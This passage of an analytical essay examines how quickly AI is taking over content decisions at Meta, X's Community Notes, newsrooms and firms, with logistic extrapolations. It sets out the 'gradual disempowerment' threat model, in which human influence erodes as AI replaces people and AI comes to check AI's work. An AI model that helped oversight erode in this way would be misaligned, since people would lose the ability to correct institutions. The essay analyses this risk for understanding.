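Meta and X also avoid much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Each builds its own models, turns them into moderation or fact-checking tools and uses them on its own platform, so neither has to persuade a cautious customer. The argument for slow diffusion applies better to newspapers and conferences that buy AI from someone else, because they have to assess the product, train people and sometimes negotiate with a union.

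Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, summarises their prediction that more and more of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI. Editors who check AI drafts fit this prediction. The software company that doubled its output fits it less well, because people reviewed a smaller share of its code changes as AI wrote more of them.

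When METR found in November that models still struggled with judgement, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. His argument would still apply if models overcame such weaknesses, because institutions could be slow to adopt even a model with excellent judgement.

### If small handovers add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues are less reassured by gradual change. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them. A ministry, for example, needs officials, who can object to an order, leak it or resign. As AI replaces such people, institutions depend less on human cooperation, and the public can lose influence even if its formal rights stay the same.

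In this account, each employer only has to find AI cheaper or better for one more task, while those who hold back lose ground to competitors. No AI system has to seek power, and no sudden leap in ability is needed. Changes in one part of society can then reinforce changes in another. For instance, if AI systems choose most of what people read, voters may find it harder to organise against the automation of public services.

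AI can shape most news stories even if each institution delegates only a modest share of its decisions. Suppose a story depends on five decisions: whether a newsroom notices it, how the draft begins, whether a platform removes a post about it, how high a feed ranks that post, and whether a chatbot mentions it. If AI makes each decision for a randomly chosen fifth of stories, only 33% of stories (0.8⁵) avoid AI decisions altogether, and AI shapes the other 67% at some point. If AI made each decision for half of stories, it would shape 97% of them.

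One weakness of the argument is that it gives a direction but no speed, so a few years of slow adoption could not refute it. Another is that people can reverse handovers. Politico shut down its unedited AI products, Apple suspended its news summaries, and a judge ordered the government to withdraw its cancellations of humanities grants. But in each of those cases somebody could identify the harm and the organisation responsible. Nobody is responsible for the combined effect of five separate decisions, and readers cannot complain about missing a story if they don't know it exists.

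Another objection is that people can give up tasks without giving up control. An editor-in-chief controls a newspaper although she writes little of it. Her control depends on being able to recognise bad work and replace whoever produced it. That kind of control weakens if AI also does the checking, as may happen when an area chair asks a language model to summarise reviews that another model wrote. More capable AI could also help people oversee institutions, if those people can choose and run the systems that do the checking.

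In a November 2026 dispute over whether AI companies intend to transfer power to their systems, some critics accused Anthropic of planning to do so, while the newsletter *AI #196* countered that there was no plan. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the transfer could happen without one.

### Why forecasts of general AI are a poor substitute

None of these forecasts covers who will decide what platforms remove or newspapers publish. The AI Futures Project predicts that AI will automate programming and later "virtually all cognitive tasks". Questions about the arrival of general AI on forecasting sites such as Metaculus don't cover those decisions either.

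An institution could delegate decisions about content years before AI matches human experts, or years after. Mason City's school district removed library books in 2023 on the advice of ChatGPT, which was not general AI. A newspaper can refuse to let an AI system choose its front page even after the system has become better than the editor at choosing it.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also forecast what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, deliberately leaving out the chance that governments will slow it down. That makes sense for a forecast of technology, but laws, contracts and public pressure are among the main influences on who decides about content.

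Predictions about particular systems are more relevant to the question, but they are few and their record is mixed. Alexios Mantzarlis and the R Street think tank both underestimated how fast AI's share of the notes on X would grow, while Mark Zuckerberg overestimated how soon AI agents could do the work of Meta's product teams. These errors may have gone in opposite directions because note-writing consists of short, separate tasks, unlike product development.

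### How to extrapolate a share

Where there is no forecast, past shares can give a rough idea of the pace. Analysts often use a logistic curve rather than a straight line, because a share cannot rise by the same number of points forever. This S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

The curve becomes a straight line if each share, *p*, is converted into log-odds:

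log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, or the number of AI decisions for every human one. At a share of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 and the log-odds are −2.2. At 50%, the odds are even and the log-odds are 0. If AI's share rises from 10% to 50% in six months, its log-odds rise by 2.2. After another six months at the same rate, they reach +2.2, which is odds of 9 to 1, or a share of 90%. A straight line would also reach 90% then, but six months later it would reach 130%, which is impossible, while the logistic curve would reach about 99%.

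Meta's timetable fits this example. It runs from about half of human review requests in June 2026 to a target of 90%, for certain types of content, by the end of the year. Meta has not disclosed the share for December 2025. If it was about 10%, Meta could reach the target without speeding up, provided the remaining cases are as easy to hand over as the earlier ones.

Community Notes offers a better test because it has several dated figures. AI wrote 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and 22.9% in early February 2026. If we date those figures to 15 December and 5 February, the log-odds rose from −2.09 to −1.21 in 52 days, or about 0.5 a month. The table extends that rate to later months. It also shows a second logistic curve that passes through the same two points but levels off at 60% instead of 100%.

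| Date | Predicted, with a ceiling of 100% | Predicted, with a ceiling of 60% | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2026 | 60% | 48% | 50.3% (eight AI accounts) |
| Mid-June 2026 | 73% | 53% | 52% (X's system alone) |
| Mid-September 2026 | 93% | 59% | 55% (X's accounts alone) |

The ordinary curve predicted that AI would write half of helpful notes by mid-April, which was much closer to the truth than Mantzarlis's forecast of December 2026. By September, though, the curve was badly wrong. Counting other AI writers' notes would raise the observed share, but probably not by enough to match the prediction. X's accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes that month, and even if the rest had been rated helpful twice as often as X's, AI's total share of helpful notes would have been only about 67%.

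The curve with a 60% ceiling fits much better, but only because it was chosen using the later figures. In February, no one could have told from the two shares which ceiling was right. Similarly, METR says it does not fit logistic curves to its time horizons because, with data from only the early part of the curve, small differences can produce very different final levels.

The same method gives a much slower pace for American firms. The Census figures of 18% and 22%, eight months apart, imply a rise in log-odds of about 0.03 a month, roughly a sixteenth of the early rate for helpful notes. If that rate continued, half of firms would use AI around the end of 2029 and 90% in 2035. Those dates are uncertain because the percentages are rounded. The Census figures also measure whether a firm uses AI at all, whereas the figures from X measure how much of one task AI performs.

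### Why growth levels off

The ceiling on X is partly due to how the company designed the system. AI writers can use only the feeds X gives them, and in June 2026 even the largest feed contained only 73% of the posts on which people had written helpful notes, according to Miller and colleagues. The model that chooses posts for X's own writer then dropped more of them, leaving 56%. X could raise both figures by widening the feeds or relaxing the selection, at the risk of sending volunteers more unnecessary notes.

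Companies also tend to delegate the hardest cases last. Miller and colleagues found that human notes often did well on fast-changing subjects and on those that required "nuanced awareness". A model's ability can be uneven even among tasks of similar length. In METR's tests, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If content decisions follow a similar pattern, a company can quickly delegate the cases its model always gets right, but running the same model again will not help with those it always gets wrong.

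The supply of human ratings also limits how many notes can appear. Of the notes on X still without a verdict, 54% had fewer than the ten or so ratings they need to be shown publicly. If AI writers propose twice as many notes while volunteers cast the same number of ratings, many of the extra notes will wait for ratings. This limits AI's share of published notes less directly, and AI could still gain share by reaching raters first, as X's system often does.

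Law can require people to take part in some decisions and leave the rest open to automation, as EU law does with complaints. TikTok receives about 60 complaints for every 1,000 restrictions. If software made every first decision and a person reviewed every complaint, software alone would make 1,000 of the 1,060 decisions, or 94%. A law that required human review before any account was closed would change that maximum share, and an extrapolation from earlier figures would not account for the change.
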